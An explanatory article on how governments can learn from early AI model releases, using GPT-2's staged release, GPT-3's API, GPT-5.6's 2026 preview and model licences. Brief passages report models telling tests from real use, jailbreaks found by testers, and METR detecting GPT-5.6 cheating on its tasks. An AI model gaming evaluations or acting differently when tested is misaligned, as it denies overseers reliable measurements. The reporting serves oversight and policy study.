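# Using early AI model releases to learn how to regulate more capable ones

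## What it means to learn from a release

Learning from releases is an approach to AI regulation in which governments use the models that companies release today as evidence for the rules that will govern stronger models later. A model is a trained AI system, such as one that runs a chatbot or a coding assistant. Releasing it means making it available to people outside the company, who may be a few partners, paying customers or anyone who wants to download the files. Every release produces some information. Users find purposes the developer had not thought of, safeguards work or fail, and officials learn whether existing laws fit the product. Supporters of the approach want authorities to gather this information deliberately, and early enough to act on it.

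Legislators worry most about the successors of today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Nobody can observe those successors before they exist, which is the reason for trying to learn from earlier releases.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government could still redirect it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Years later the harms are clear, but by then firms have invested, people have arranged their work around the product, and any change hurts somebody with the means to resist it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his statement that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

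Collingridge also offered advice, which gets less attention than the dilemma. He distrusted expert forecasts, which he found too optimistic and too closely tied to the organisations that paid for them. He preferred decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a wrong decision the "control cost". Long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure all raise it.

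In AI policy, this problem is called the "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. They write that capabilities change fast while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This differs from Collingridge's version in two ways. Bad rules can become entrenched as well as bad technologies. The technology also keeps changing during the wait, so by the time evidence about a model is available, its developer may have already replaced it.

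Laboratory testing before release helps, but Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. More models can now also tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Some of the missing evidence therefore has to come from models in actual use.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that, over four decades, regulators have fared better than Collingridge's starkest wording of the dilemma suggests. They coped well when a new product caused harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a novel engine emits known pollutants. They also coped with nuclear power and civil aviation, where risks were hard to calculate but a small number of competent operators could build in many layers of protection. They did worse with newly discovered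 mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to belong mostly with these hard cases. It does share one helpful trait with nuclear power, which is that few organisations can afford to build a leading system. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, although anyone with a computer can use the finished model.

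### From a release to a rule

The European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023) says that regulatory learning occurs whenever regulators gain insight into the risks and opportunities of a new technology, or into gaps in the rules that apply to it. A slightly stricter definition is more useful here: regulatory learning occurs only when authorities gather evidence about a technology or a rule and use it to write or revise rules.

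For AI models the process forms a chain of five steps:

1. a release under stated conditions;
2. a record of what happens;
3. an inference from the record;
4. a rule based on the inference;
5. revision of the rule as new evidence comes in.

Suppose a company has developed an assistant that pays bills from a user's bank account, and a financial regulator wants to know whether the law should require such assistants to ask for approval before each payment. The regulator lets the company offer the product to 10,000 volunteers for six months, on condition that the company refunds any loss and can switch the assistant off at once. The company randomly assigns half the volunteers to a version that asks before every payment and the other half to a version that pays without asking.

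The company logs all payments and tells the regulator about each one that a user or a bank reports as wrong. After six months, there have been 30 wrong payments in the group that had to give approval and 120 in the other. The regulator infers that asking first prevents about three-quarters of wrong payments, at least with this model and with people like these volunteers, and makes approval compulsory. A year later, a better assistant hardly ever pays the wrong person. But users have grown tired of the prompts and approve them unread, and fraudsters who noticed this have begun to send fake invoices. The regulator then changes the rule. The assistant now has to ask only before the first payment to a new recipient, and the bank has to check that recipient's name.

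Real cases seldom run so smoothly. The conditions of a release hold only while somebody can enforce them, and with open weights (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download) nobody can recall the model once it is released. The later steps can also fail, even when the evidence is good. In *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, Asveld (2016) describes the European Union's support for biofuels, which began in 2003 with an obligation to blend them into transport fuel. Evidence then grew that using farmland for fuel leads farmers to clear land elsewhere, which can release so much carbon that the fuel may be worse for the climate than the petrol it replaces. The European Commission proposed to cap the contribution of food-based biofuels at 5 per cent. Member states and an industry that had already invested pushed the cap up to 7 per cent and kept the land-clearing effect out of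 the carbon accounts.

Asveld recommends starting small and scaling up, but she doubts that small-scale production would have shown the Union the land-clearing effect with any accuracy, because the effect arises through world food markets. Starting small is meant to escape Collingridge's dilemma, but cautious AI releases can run into it again. A release to a few thousand people can still be stopped, but it may not reveal effects that need millions of users, such as a change in hiring or in what people believe.

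In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) trace how evidence travels from companies to lawmakers under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Individual firms produce the first evidence as they work out how to comply. National authorities, standards bodies and the Union's AI Office collect and filter it before it reaches the European Commission, the one body in their scheme that can adapt the rules. A single firm's experience is too weak a signal to lead to a change in the rules. They also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful for a time, because firms and officials learn by working out what a vague duty means in practice, and a rule that fixes every detail too early stops that learning.

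Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, propose a five-stage cycle for the same law: map, assess, report, learn, adapt. Their cycle starts from an existing legal duty that engineers must work out how to test, whereas the chain above starts from a model for which the right rule may still be unknown. In both, the last stage, which institutions most easily leave out, changes the rules themselves. Buscemi and colleagues stress that experiments do not produce regulatory learning automatically. Somebody has to set the objectives beforehand, keep the negative results, report in a form that allows comparison, and have a route by which findings can change guidance or law.

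### Three kinds of lesson

A release can teach three different things, and the bill-paying assistant shows all of them.

**Lessons about the model** concern what it can do and how it fails. Someone reading the logs might find that the assistant confuses companies with similar names.

**Lessons about users and society** concern what people do with the model and how that affects everyone else. By the third month, for example, most volunteers might approve a payment within a second of seeing the prompt, which tests of the model alone would not have revealed.

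A release can teach **lessons about rules and institutions**. For example, the regulator might find that the bank and the company count "wrong payments" differently, or that no law requires the bank to report them.

Asveld makes a similar division for biofuels, into learning about impacts, institutions and values. In the division used here, values fall under society, and they deserve more attention than people working from log files are likely to give them. European biofuel policy was meant to both help the climate and raise farmers' incomes. Politicians spoke mostly of the climate, and the conflict between the two aims was openly discussed only when the evidence showed that they had to choose. The payments regulator has a smaller version of the same problem. The trial can measure how many errors a prompt prevents, but somebody still has to decide how much annoyance is acceptable for each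 error avoided.

The three kinds of lesson need different records. A developer working alone can learn a good deal about its model before any release. To learn about users, it needs enough actual users over a long enough period. Lessons about institutions tend to require the authorities to take part, since much of what they learn comes from trying to apply the law. For example, Buscemi and colleagues note that translating a legal duty into a test can expose a conflict between two laws, or show that no adequate test exists for something the law requires.

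### Accidental lessons and designed experiments

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have operated it too little to judge its benefits and risks from experience. Introducing such a technology into society amounts to a "de facto" social experiment, because surprises are likely however carefully its makers have thought ahead. He contrasts this with deliberate experimentation, in which people introduce the technology gradually, monitor the effects, and use them to improve both the technology and how it is introduced.

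If the company had launched its assistant to all its customers on one day, complaints would still have shown the regulator that wrong payments happen. But the regulator would not have known how many payments the complaints came from, or whether a prompt would have prevented the wrong ones, because there would have been no group with prompts to compare. A designed release starts with a question and some idea of which answer would lead to which rule, and the question determines the conditions of the release and what is recorded.

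Governments have so far learned most of what they know about AI incidents by accident. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such events prove that a harm is possible, which is very useful when people had dismissed it as hypothetical, but they are a poor guide to how often the harm occurs or which safeguard would have prevented it.

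A designed release need not be a randomised trial, however. Van de Poel points out that social experiments with technology usually have no single scientist in charge and proceed by trial and error, so it has to be clear who monitors them, who evaluates them and who can stop them. His framework has sixteen conditions, including that experimenters first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, scale up gradually, and can adapt or stop the experiment. Some of the conditions concern what an experiment can teach and others concern what it may do to people, and a release could meet one group but not the other.

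### The instruments, and the disagreement about them

Developers and regulators rely mainly on four instruments to learn from a release. With staged access, a developer gives more users access in stages and watches what happens, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. Licences attach conditions to a model, either through a contract between developer and user or through a government permit for the developer. Developers can also be required or encouraged to document what a model can do, how they tested it and what went wrong, as California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now requires of large companies. In a regulatory sandbox, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised, selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from certain rules.

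GovAI supports this approach, arguing that companies hold much of the expertise, so a law should require them to disclose their evidence and should give public bodies the means to check it. It expects the results to improve later policy. European lawmakers expressed a similar hope in the AI Act, which lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" as a purpose of its sandboxes. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) also treats certification, market surveillance, penalties and court appeals as ways of learning.

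Critics ask who bears the risk while others learn. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a framework for permanent experimentation that settles whose knowledge counts and "who bears technological uncertainty", and finds the resulting legal order less stable than it looks. Medical researchers address a similar concern by obtaining informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this approach fails for technology because each affected person would hold a veto and the information they would need often does not exist yet. He would instead require approval by democratically legitimate bodies, protection for vulnerable people and a right to withdraw. However, a right to withdraw does little for someone defrauded by a stranger using a model, because the victim never chose to use it.

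A harder objection is that some harms cannot be undone. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that letting regulation lag behind a technology and then catch up counts as a success only if natural systems can absorb the damage in the meantime without suddenly collapsing. Nuclear and aviation operators partly avoided this problem by studying minor failures to learn about major ones. It is much less certain that small AI incidents resemble large ones closely enough for the same method to work, and the case for learning from early releases depends heavily on whether they do.

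## Releasing models in stages

A developer can stage a release in two ways. It can give more people access to one finished model at each step, perhaps starting with its own staff and a few outside testers and ending with the public. Or it can build versions of different sizes and publish the smallest first, holding back the others while it watches what people do. Both methods give the developer time to observe. With the first, it must predict how the public will behave from the behaviour of selected users. Releasing by size is closer to the problem that legislators face, because the developer must predict what a stronger model will do from what a weak one does.

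### How a stage produces evidence

At each stage, the developer chooses who can use the model, and this limits what the developer can learn. Business partners can find out whether the product works and whether its safeguards get in the way of honest work. They reveal little about fraudsters, because the developer chose partners partly to exclude them. To study attacks, developers also use red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards. Red teamers can establish that an attack is possible, but not how many people would try it.

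A developer can record more about how a model is used when it runs on the developer's servers. Customers often reach such a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer can log each request, link it to an account and block the account if necessary. If people download the model and run it themselves, the developer can't see their requests and has to look for public evidence of how they use it, for example on forums.

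A popular service produces far more logs than staff can read. Developers therefore use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to pick out suspicious conversations, and investigators then look at the accounts behind them. But classifiers mostly find the kinds of misuse their makers had in mind. To find other kinds, developers need outsiders to complain or investigators to read a sample of the unflagged conversations.

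Small stages can also miss rare events. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards, forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's rule on harassment. If violations occur independently at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 58 per cent for 10,000 replies at the forecast rate. A developer that wanted a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation would need about 35,000 replies. In practice it would probably need more, because violations tend to come from the same few users, and a small trial may not include any of them.

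At the end of each stage, the developer normally decides whether to widen access, wait or pull back, although it could hand that decision to an independent board. It could also write down beforehand which results would stop the next stage. Without such a rule, the people weighing the evidence can decide how much misuse is too much after they have seen the results, and they often have a product waiting to be released.

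### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, which was new at the time. OpenAI had trained four versions, the largest with about twelve times as many parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training) as the smallest. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the company held back the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. They expected larger versions to write better text, so what they learned from each version could inform the decision about the next.

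| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated version of that report |

In its February announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI described the partial release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where people who find a flaw tell the maker before they tell the public. So the experiment concerned how researchers ought to publish powerful models at least as much as what GPT-2 would do once it was released. It resembles van de Poel's deliberate experimentation in that OpenAI scaled up gradually,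 monitored the effects and used what it found. But Solaiman and colleagues list considerations that favoured each further release and don't say how much misuse would have prevented one.

Four research institutions worked with the larger versions of GPT-2 under a partner agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise its text after further training on specialised material. Cornell's work suggested that each increase in size made less difference to whether people could detect the text. A developer can only find a pattern like this by comparing several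 sizes, so the series of versions was useful here.

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, because they treated public discussion of misuse as an early sign of private development. They found such discussion, but it had declined by the time of the May release. Those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, though a small number had announced explicit plans. Some discussed spam and phishing, but the staff found no code or documentation for building a tool to do either.

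Solaiman and colleagues gave "minimal evidence of misuse" as one reason for publishing the two largest versions. They also cited useful applications, such as code completion and grammar correction, and what they had learned from partners and other researchers.

Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged a gap in their monitoring. They sorted potential abusers into three groups by skill and resources, and could observe the lower two fairly well. They considered the top group, highly skilled and well-funded organisations such as hackers who work for a state, the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and also the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting such actors, and left most of that work to governments and specialised companies.

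### What GPT-2's quiet release could show

Failing to find misuse is stronger evidence that none occurred when the search was more likely to detect it. Suppose that in February OpenAI had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that amateurs would misuse GPT-2 and the same chance that a state agency would, and that its monitoring would detect 90 per cent of amateur campaigns but only 5 per cent of state campaigns. If it then found neither, the probability of an amateur campaign would fall to about 9 per cent, while the probability of a state campaign would fall only to about 49 per cent. These detection rates are invented, but Solaiman and colleagues also describe amateur campaigns as easier to detect than state ones. The nine months without detected misuse were therefore good evidence that amateurs had not misused the model, but almost no evidence about whether state agencies had.

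The forum record may also be distorted by publicity. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement prompted people to discuss misuse. If so, the amount of discussion in the spring partly reflected that coverage, and its decline may show that the coverage had faded. The observation period was also short for some harms, since they say it takes time to build language models into the tools and communities that abusers use.

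Outsiders also affected the experiment by replicating GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich did so and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that they could. After that, OpenAI could still delay its own largest version, but it no longer controlled access to that kind of model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that motivated people could replicate the results even if the company released nothing more. The Brown replication unintentionally gave OpenAI a little evidence about what happens when a comparable model is public. It also made the effects of each stage harder to interpret, since anyone who wanted more than the official release could use the Brown model instead.

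The largest difficulty in judging the staged release is that OpenAI released GPT-2 only once, so the record can't show whether the delay prevented harm. The full model may have been harmless in February 2019 either way, in which case the delay was unnecessary. Or the delay may have prevented some harm by giving researchers time to develop detection methods and letting the excitement die down.

OpenAI and one of its former staff have since argued about which account to believe. In early 2025 the company published a post called *How we think about safety and alignment*. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) compares the post with the company's earlier position. In the post, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. People who expect a leap have reason to practise for it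 by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it now saw progress as continuous, which favours releasing systems and learning from their use.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and was second author on the 2019 report, replied that no part of the GPT-2 decision was based on expecting a leap. In his view, the release "was 100% consistent" with the company's current policy of iterative deployment, under which it releases successive models and uses each to make the next one safer. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step.

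Brundage seems to be right about the history. He was defending his own work, but the 2019 report predates the quarrel, and it justifies the stages by pointing to steady improvement with size and the use of findings from smaller models. That reasoning fits an expectation of gradual change. The record doesn't show whether the caution was excessive, because nobody knows what an immediate release would have done.

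Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called this a "very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". The worry applies to regulators too, because if they read every uneventful release as proof that the precautions were wasted, they will drop precautions that worked.

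Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. GPT-2's release came fairly close to this, since each version had two to three times as many parameters as the one before. Trager doubted that OpenAI could count on such small differences between its later systems.

### What paying customers did

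In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API, starting with a private beta. The weights stayed on the company's servers, so it could observe customers' behaviour directly instead of inferring it from forums. It also reviewed proposed uses and capped how much text each customer could generate and how fast.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems around the dangers that it and outside researchers expected, such as misleading political content and malware written with Codex, its model for computer code. The misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had thought of other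 kinds but not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI limited the length of the texts that customers could generate because earlier influence campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot with longer texts and found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its policies. The company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. This is a small example of how a release can lead to a revised rule, although the process took place inside one company and the rule was its own.

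The post is weaker evidence of how common each kind of misuse was. OpenAI does not say how many customers it had in total, or how the hundreds of offenders divided among spam, politics and everything else. It wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Someone who advertises fake medicine to thousands of people is also easy to notice, whereas a competent influence operation tries to look like an ordinary customer, so the surprise may be partly due to which misuse OpenAI could detect. Still, a regulator who had written rules in 2020 from the research literature alone would probably have concentrated on political disinformation and missed much of what customers did. OpenAI also found that academic tests of language models often failed to reflect the problems it saw in practice, which suggests that more laboratory work of the same kind would not have helped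 much.

All of this depends on the weights staying on the server. In August 2022 the company Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion to researchers first, and 12 days later it published the weights for anyone to download. People who have the weights can run a model without a host's filters and logs, and the developer can no longer correct a fault in their copies or return to an earlier stage. A hosted model leaves more room for second thoughts. In June 2026 Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after the US Commerce Department banned foreign access to them. The government lifted the restrictions later that month, after talks that led Anthropic to add cybersecurity safeguards, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

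A developer that wants to publish open weights can still do so in stages, by running a hosted trial first or by publishing small versions before large ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But the developer can't recall weights once they are published, so it can apply what it learns from each version only to later ones.

### GPT-5.6 and the American government

OpenAI chose the stages for GPT-2 and GPT-3 itself, but in June 2026 the US government asked it to stage the release of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government wanted the model to go to a short list of trusted partners first, and that it would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request grew out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one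 for science and technology. The officials were concerned about what hackers could do with a capable model.

Three weeks earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom developers and the government would choose together. Officials would also develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and use it to decide which models the framework covers. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

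OpenAI's preview began on 26 June, before the framework existed (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company and the officials had to improvise, and they have described the result differently. Altman spoke of approval. Roytburg and Nolan report that, according to OpenAI, the company shared names and the government gave feedback. After OpenAI had announced the public launch, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. Anyone trying to learn from the episode therefore lacks an agreed account of even who chose the users and by what criteria. The next section discusses the legal implications.

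The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports about 20 partners. They were organisations that already had an account representative at OpenAI. There was no application form or waiting list for anyone else, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The partners could use the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, but not through ChatGPT.

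In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work. Twenty known organisations are well suited to answering the second question, because they do plenty of normal work and will complain when the model refuses to help. They could contribute little on misuse, since both OpenAI and the government had reason to trust them.

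OpenAI agreed reluctantly. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model". The company objected publicly that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. This is a real drawback of releasing a model with cyber abilities in stages, because if attackers already have other tools, every week of delay leaves defenders without a better one.

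OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In between, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during its discussions with the government, but he did not say what they were.

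On the day of the launch, OpenAI published the system card, which summarises the work of several outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. In every round of testing so far, the institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards for many different requests, in this case about cybersecurity. It often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific methods, but the institute expects further testing to uncover similar ones. An outside attacker would presumably need longer, because the institute had more insight into the safeguards, including real-time feedback from the classifiers.

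The evaluation organisation METR detected so much cheating by the model on its software tasks that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and SecureBio found the model highly capable on all of its benchmarks relevant to biosecurity.

It is hard to credit the preview with much of this. Four private red-teaming organisations had started work on 3 June, more than three weeks before the first partner logged in, and such tests don't need customers. On the preview's own questions, the system card's chapter on safeguards gives figures from evaluations and red teaming but none from the partners' use. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and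 can inconvenience innocent users. It doesn't say how often the 20 partners were wrongly refused, or whether their complaints led to any of the "many changes".

Officials may have kept a record of what they tested, what OpenAI changed and whether the change worked, which would help them write the permanent framework. But neither Altman nor the White House official described the government's findings, and the order's testing process is classified. Legislators, other developers and outside researchers therefore have no good way to judge whether 13 days was too long or too short, or whether the length mattered.

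The system card describes one instructive use of an earlier release, and it did not require a preview. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who had allowed it to use their data. It removed the last reply from each conversation, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and used software to label the new replies that broke its rules. From the results, OpenAI predicted that the overall rate of violations would stay about the same, with forbidden sexual content rising from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies and unacceptable replies about mental health falling from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent.

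To test the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the result with the model's actual behavior. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, which is good for events this rare. However, OpenAI could not properly check the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 system card because it had changed the procedure since then. The method can also miss problems that arise when people ask a stronger model for things they would not have bothered to ask a weaker one, because old conversations contain few such requests.

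### Restricted programmes and use inside the company

Some developers keep a model or an ability at an early stage for longer because the work they want from it suits a limited group. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a restricted programme for finding security flaws in software with AI. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws, so outsiders can count the results. In November 2026, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck ("Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes"). VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws.

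The percentage may make repair look slower than it is, because maintainers may have received many of the reports only recently and may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. It also counts trivial and catastrophic bugs equally. Even so, the gap is so wide that repair looks like the bottleneck, an institutional problem that tests of the model would not have revealed. A government that wanted safer software might do more good by paying maintainers than by requiring developers to search for more flaws. The ledger doesn't show what would happen if everyone had the same access, because it records only what people with permission found and reported, and criminals would not report the flaws they found.

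The first stage comes before release, when a developer's own staff start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model revealed failures that existing tests had missed, and that the company turned these failures into new tests. OpenAI announced in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for what the developer plans to do with it.

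A safety case at each step would explain in writing why the evidence justifies going further, which the GPT-2 release lacked. Critics could then check that reasoning against what happened next. But staff use produces even less public evidence than a preview with 20 partners, so a regulator can learn from it only if the company shares its records, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

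## Licences from developers and permission from governments

One way to get records of how people use a model is to make supplying them a condition of access. Licences usually set such conditions, but the word has two meanings in AI policy. A developer's licence is a contract that sets out what users may do with a model, while a government licence is permission for a company to build or release one. Somebody who breaks a developer's licence risks a lawsuit if the developer finds out, whereas a company that releases a model without a required government licence breaks the law.

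### Contracts with users

A behavioural-use licence lets people download a model and build on it, provided they avoid certain uses. Many of these licences are known as Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, wrote one that forbids users "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit much the same conduct and add some commercial conditions.

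In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) studied an online tool that assembles a RAIL licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. People used it to write just over 300 licences in 14 months. The most common clauses concerned deception, illegal acts and malware. Clauses about activities that risk death or injury were the least common, probably because people found it hard to imagine a text generator hurting anyone. The chosen clauses are thus a fair record of what developers worried about when they released a model, but they don't show what users did with it.

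Estimates of how common these licences are vary. McDuff and colleagues found that almost 650,000 of the 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, had a licence. About 12 per cent of those had behavioural restrictions, while 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, classified the licences differently and put 19 per cent in their category for machine-learning licences with use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the share passed 20 per cent within 18 months of mid-2022. If that figure is comparable with their own, the share of restricted licences has since fallen, even though more models carry them.

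Counting models may also exaggerate the reach of Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), RAIL ranked second among licence types by number of models but only fourth by downloads. Users who dislike RAIL's restrictions on use can choose prominent model families without them, such as Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi.

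Checking whether users obey is much harder. Behavioural-use licences commonly require anyone who builds an application on the model to include the original terms, so that the restrictions reach the next user. To see how often this happens, Jewitt and colleagues searched code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, for the names of 9,112 popular models. They confirmed that the code ran the model and compared the model's licence with the application's. In 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application, restrictive terms in the model's licence were missing from the application's. Among models with use restrictions, only 0.4 per cent of the links led to an application with a licence of the same type.

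These are paperwork breaches, and they reveal little about banned uses. Whether an application includes the clause on harassment doesn't show whether anyone uses it to harass people. Jewitt and colleagues caution that their method simplifies licence conflicts and is not a definitive legal reading. Their software could resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts in applications by suggesting a compatible licence, which makes carelessness a more likely explanation than defiance.

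Large companies neglect even simpler duties. The popular MIT and Apache licences restrict almost no uses, but anyone who passes on the work must include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 AI artefacts that leading organisations had published under such licences and found both items in only 7. None of the 116 from Google or the 133 from Meta had both.

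A developer can enforce a restriction only if it learns of the breach. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Software can scan public code to find out whether a program uses a restricted model, but it may not reveal whether the owner uses the program for fraud. McDuff and colleagues suggest collecting complaints from the public, and hiding marks in models or their outputs so that investigators can trace them. Until such methods work, a small number of enforcement cases would be poor evidence that users comply.

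A regulator can learn very little from a behavioural-use licence alone, because nobody has to report what they use the model for or how many people use it. Without those figures, the regulator can't calculate a rate of misuse. The licence does give the developer grounds to act against an offender it discovers by other means, and it may deter companies that care about their reputation. But *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders who need compliance to add separate contracts or gated access, where people must request permission to download the files. An application form would at least produce a list of users and their stated purposes. It would also offend many open-source programmers, who object to use restrictions because they value the freedom to run software for any purpose.

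### A contract that asked for research

OpenAI's 2019 agreement with its GPT-2 research partners was quite different because it gave them access only for non-commercial research. Solaiman and colleagues explain that OpenAI negotiated at length with prospective partners to find terms that everyone accepted. It then published a generic version of the agreement for others to adapt.

The arrangement produced evidence that OpenAI could use. The company published research by its partners at Cornell and the Middlebury Institute in the appendices of its report, and researchers from both institutions co-authored the report. This probably helped the findings reach the people deciding on the next release, but it also meant that some of the outside experts were no longer fully independent of OpenAI.

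OpenAI hoped that such partnerships would be "a scalable tool" for studying powerful models, but working with four partners after long negotiations did little to test whether the approach scales. Academics who sign a research contract also differ from the general public in the ways that matter for misuse. A developer could combine the two approaches by restricting everyone's use and requiring businesses with large products to report how they use the model, but it would have trouble checking the reports unless it hosted the model itself. The GPT-2 partners also wanted to publish what they found, whereas a government often needs information from companies that would rather keep it private.

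### Required tests and a power to refuse

Governments can overcome this reluctance by requiring the evidence before they grant permission. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine proposals to regulate frontier models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines. Under what they call approval regulation, the regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

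The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A firm that must convince a regulator stricter than itself will run more experiments than it would have chosen to and follow the regulator's methods more closely. Drug companies also earn more from new medicines than from old ones, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the system's main cost is the experiments, not the agency's decision. Much of what the public gets in return for slower approval is therefore evidence.

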